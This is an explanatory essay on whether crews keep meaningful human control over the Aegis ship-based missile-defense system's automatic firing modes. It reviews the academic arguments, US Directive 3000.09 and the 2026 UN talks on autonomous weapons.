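The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for meaningful human control that doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button. They took it from a theory of moral responsibility with two conditions. The mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person responsible must have made that mechanism their own.

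An Auto-Special statement can't by itself respond to the fact that a low, fast track is a friendly jet with a broken transponder, but the computer and the watch team together can if someone hears the pilot on the radio and turns the key in time. The test is therefore whether the whole ship, including its crew, would have held fire given a good reason to.

### Four requirements on an Aegis ship

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and what is happening around them. Aegis officers are well placed to understand the targeting rules, because a doctrine statement is a short list of conditions that they can read and test. They may know less about the state of their equipment, as the crew of USS Gettysburg did when the ship's identification system was failing. To know what is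 happening around it, an SM-3 crew depends on the track, which it can't check against its own radar during engage on remote.

Whether 100 seconds is enough depends on how much the crew has to find out. It is probably enough for one missile, since even a manual shot would leave about half of that time for checking the track. If five missiles arrive together and the crew handles them one by one, working the controls could take all 100 seconds. When the crew's own ship is the target, they may have nine to 20 seconds, according to the captains' estimates from the Red Sea.

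The crew can intervene before launch by withholding the order or leaving the key on red, and after launch by trying to destroy the interceptor in flight. This power is of little use to an operator who has no time to find a reason to use it. In Auto-Special, an operator who first looks at a track as the key turns can at best abort the shot.

Holding a captain accountable for a launch doesn't prove that the captain controlled it. Navy investigators blamed Gettysburg's captain most for the jet the ship shot down, but a captain answers for everything the ship fires, even a missile the watch fires while the captain is asleep. Responsibility for ballistic missile defense is also more spread out. If a town goes undefended because a headquarters staff left it off the defended asset list, an inquiry into the ship's conduct may never reach the people who made that choice.

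When an officer examines and orders an SM-3 shot at a single missile, the shot seems to meet all four requirements reasonably well. An automatic shot during a large attack meets them only if decisions people made beforehand count as control.

### The case that people are in control

Scharre thinks this arrangement amounts to meaningful human control, because a captain who activates a doctrine statement has already decided to fire. The months officers spend drafting and testing the statements give this argument some support.

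The argument is also easier to accept when the target is a ballistic missile. Many of the hardest judgments in the laws of war are about people, such as whether someone is a fighter or is trying to surrender, and how many civilians are nearby. Intercepting a warhead in space raises few of these questions, although debris could still hurt someone below. The officer mainly has to judge whether the missile is real, where it will land and whether stopping it is worth an interceptor. The computer predicts the landing point much better than a person could.

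The task is also narrow. The ship, with a trained crew on board, looks for objects on ballistic paths and fires at them from a known position, rather than moving through a city in search of targets.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the standard of meaningful human control with one of command. They are mostly Australian academics, and their subject is military robots and AI, not Aegis. They argue that "control" implies simple machines and a person who micromanages them. In Australian military doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is the narrower task of getting orders carried out. They think people should command machines as the machines become more capable.

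Their model is mission command, in which a superior explains the purpose, decides how much risk is acceptable and trusts subordinates to choose the method. The superior establishes the intent, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors what happens. An Aegis captain does all of these in some form before and during a deployment, so the model describes the captain's work quite well.

Mission command is a poor description of the computer's work. A mission order states what to achieve and leaves the method open. A doctrine statement fixes how the computer reacts without stating a purpose, so the computer can't do what an officer who knows the purpose can, such as extend it to a refugee camp left off the defended asset list. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

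Meaningful human command therefore fits the relationship between headquarters and the captain, who can use initiative, better than the one between the captain and Aegis. Calling an officer the system's commander also doesn't help the officer stop a mistake if they cannot follow what the system is doing.

### The case that control has become a formality

Bode and Watts believe that human control over air defense has already become meaningless in some situations. They argue that when the systems fire, they work too fast, and do too many complicated things, for operators to deliberate. They also argue that over several decades, engineers handed one task after another to the machine, and operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Each step was small, but together they left people with what Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

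To support this, they catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defense systems from around the world. They then examined how people and machines interacted in four systems involved in disastrous mistakes. These mistakes were the shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655 by the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, and friendly aircraft by the Patriot system.

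Bode and Watts infer that air defense systems have helped create a norm, a shared idea of what is appropriate. At least 89 militaries use these systems. Through decades of use without much public argument, governments have come to accept a small role for the operator as normal, although none announced it as a principle. Bode and Watts fear this norm will undercut any stricter standard diplomats write.

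The case studies are better evidence of how control fails than of how often it fails. Bode and Watts chose these four systems because they had been involved in failures, so the cases can't show how often operators correctly held fire. Automation also played a different part in each failure. Patriot crews accepted a wrong label from the computer, but the crew of Vincennes misread correct data and might have spared the airliner by relying on Aegis more. Bode and Watts can answer that the Vincennes crew also faced a task too hard for the time and displays available. That is plausible, but then design and workload were at fault as much as delegation to machines.

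The claim about a norm is harder to test because the norm is unwritten. The closest written equivalent is the exemption for supervised defensive weapons in US policy.

Bode and Watts disagree with Scharre's argument from advance decisions and hold that control has to exist in the specific engagement. In their view, choices made during research and development matter less than whether an operator can question the machine when it picks a target. A captain who approved a rule in March could not have judged the track that meets it in October. This objection is serious when the crew leaves a package active through a quiet week. It has less force when the captain looks at the tracks on the display and activates the package minutes before an attack, because the general decision and the particular one then nearly coincide.

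Scharre's side has a good answer on speed, because requiring deliberation does not give a crew more time. A crew with 15 seconds may have to choose between firing quickly and being hit. Bode and Watts concede that even strict training cannot remove the limits on what operators can do, and they conclude that international law should forbid weapons that go beyond those limits. A strict ban might rule out automatic defense against a sudden missile attack on a ship, and some 300 people could die without that defense. Most SM-3 crews don't face that choice, since 100 seconds is usually enough time to check and then fire.

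### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a different phrase from "meaningful human control". It does not define "appropriate", and it contains no general requirement for a person to approve each shot. It also does not prohibit any particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the department revised it.

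The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. Three high officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the need is urgent.

One exemption from the review covers operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The system must be defending an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or other platform with people aboard. The defense may be networked, and a weapon that protects an installation does not have to be located there.

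Neither "local" nor "installation" has a definition in the directive, so its application to Aegis is partly a matter of interpretation:

| What the ship defends automatically | Does the exemption apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Itself | Yes, as onboard defense of a crewed platform |
| A carrier in the same group | Yes, as networked defense of a crewed platform |
| An air base 300 km away | Probably, because the weapon may be somewhere else, though 300 km stretches the word "local" |
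| A city 300 km away | Doubtful, because a city is not an installation in the usual military sense |

On the plainest reading, the exemption does not cover the best-known SM-3 mission, defending cities in another country. A Navy lawyer could argue that a city contains installations, or that networked defense is local to whatever it protects. But the drafters named installations and platforms, and could easily have added populations or territory if they had meant to include them.

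Senior officials would then have to review and approve automatic defense of a city, but it would not be illegal. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing and displays that give operators "transparent feedback on system status". By that standard, the unnoticed identification fault on Gettysburg was a defect in the system as well as a failure by the crew.

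If an officer authorizes every SM-3 shot, the shots count as semi-autonomous under the directive and so don't need the exemption. The officer can select one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. So a captain who looks at five tracks and orders the crew to engage them all has selected the targets, even if the computer works out the timing. Activating a rule against any missile of a certain type doesn't count as selecting targets, because a type is not a specific group.

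The difference between an operator selecting a target and letting the system select it can be small. By turning the key, the team at Dahlgren arguably selected the track it had already seen, but not any other track that might have appeared before the key went back to red.

Aegis as a whole is harder to classify than a single shot. A semi-autonomous system can skip the review only if it has no mode meant to operate autonomously, and Aegis has one, Auto-Special. Aegis entered service long before the directive was first issued in 2012, but modifying an older weapon can also require review. The Navy may therefore need the exemption, or an earlier approval, for new versions of Aegis even if no crew ever fires an SM-3 automatically. The department is supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, but no such document for Aegis appears to be public.

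The directive's wording may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* called for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the existing categories. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

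### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that also restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 *Rolling text* describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects. Auto-Special would fit this description even though the captain approved the criteria, but an SM-3 shot that an officer orders probably would not. The draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later, and a government could try to use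 that to exempt missile defense.

Auto-Special would not be unlawful just for fitting the description. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Hepworth and colleagues note has replaced "meaningful human control" in the talks. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. A carefully written doctrine statement already limits the targets and the area, and the key can limit the duration. Public descriptions of Aegis do not mention a cap on the number of targets the system may engage under a statement.

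The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes two firmer rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature". Missiles are the first example it lists of such objects. The ICRC reasons that a bus carrying soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon hits it, but a missile does not become civilian. Automatic defense against missiles would be among the easiest uses to justify under these rules.

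The second rule would be less useful when the target is an aircraft. A fighter is military by nature but has people aboard, and the rule cannot protect an airliner that a crew or computer has misidentified as a fighter.

An earlier draft contained a restriction like the one the Red Cross wanted, but it had been removed by August 2026. More text was cut before the experts adopted their final report in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions ethics, predictability or reliability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and so has a stake in the outcome, but Austria's delegate also complained that important paragraphs were deleted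 at the last minute.

There is no public record of how the delegates settled the wording on human control. A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair moved those paragraphs to an informal evening session. Some governments then made clear that they thought the wording demanded little. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the wording did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. On either reading, the Navy could go on using Aegis as it does now.

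The review conference met in November to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, and halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. The majority gave up on a binding protocol and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", but Russia reportedly still refused the word "negotiate". Early on November 21 the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal force open.

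Ziegler (2026) likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. So at the end of 2026, Aegis crews were subject to the general laws of war and to American policy, but to no treaty specifically about autonomous weapons.

### From missiles to people

If governments accept automatic fire at missiles, someone may cite Aegis as a precedent for automatic fire at soldiers. That precedent would be weak, because a weapon that targets people lacks most of the features that make automation tolerable in missile defense.

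| Feature | Aegis against a ballistic missile | A drone that hunts soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a mistaken shot | Usually a wasted interceptor | Someone's life |
| Can the target's status change? | No | Yes, a soldier can surrender or be wounded |
| Harmless things that look similar | Few, such as a satellite launcher | Many, including most civilians |
| Cost of waiting | The warhead may land within minutes | Varies, and the attacker can often wait |
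| Supervision | A crew with a key and an abort button | Possibly none, if the drone loses contact |

The number of harmless lookalikes can matter more than the quality of the sensor. Suppose a drone's software recognizes 95 percent of fighters and mistakes 5 percent of civilians for fighters. In a district with 10 fighters and 200 civilians, it would classify about 10 of each as fighters, so about half of its targets would be civilians. Missile defense differs because there is no similarly large number of civilian objects following ballistic paths through space.

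Some weapons aimed at people would be closer to Aegis than this drone is. A fixed gun guarding a closed strip of border could have a defined area, a simple rule and a soldier watching with a switch, but it still could not tell whether the person in front of it was surrendering. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

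American policy makes a similar but weaker distinction. It exempts defensive systems from senior review only if they target materiel, so an autonomous weapon designed to kill people would need that review, though the reviewers could approve it.

Bode and Watts worry more about habits that spread without any argument than about explicit arguments from precedent. On an Aegis ship, such a habit is most likely to spread from missiles to crewed aircraft. The same four settings apply to both, and a military jet is materiel even with a pilot inside. A captain who has grown comfortable using Auto-Special against missiles can use it against aircraft just by activating another doctrine statement, though aircraft are much easier to misidentify. Keeping aircraft on Auto SM, as in Scharre's example, avoids this, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.
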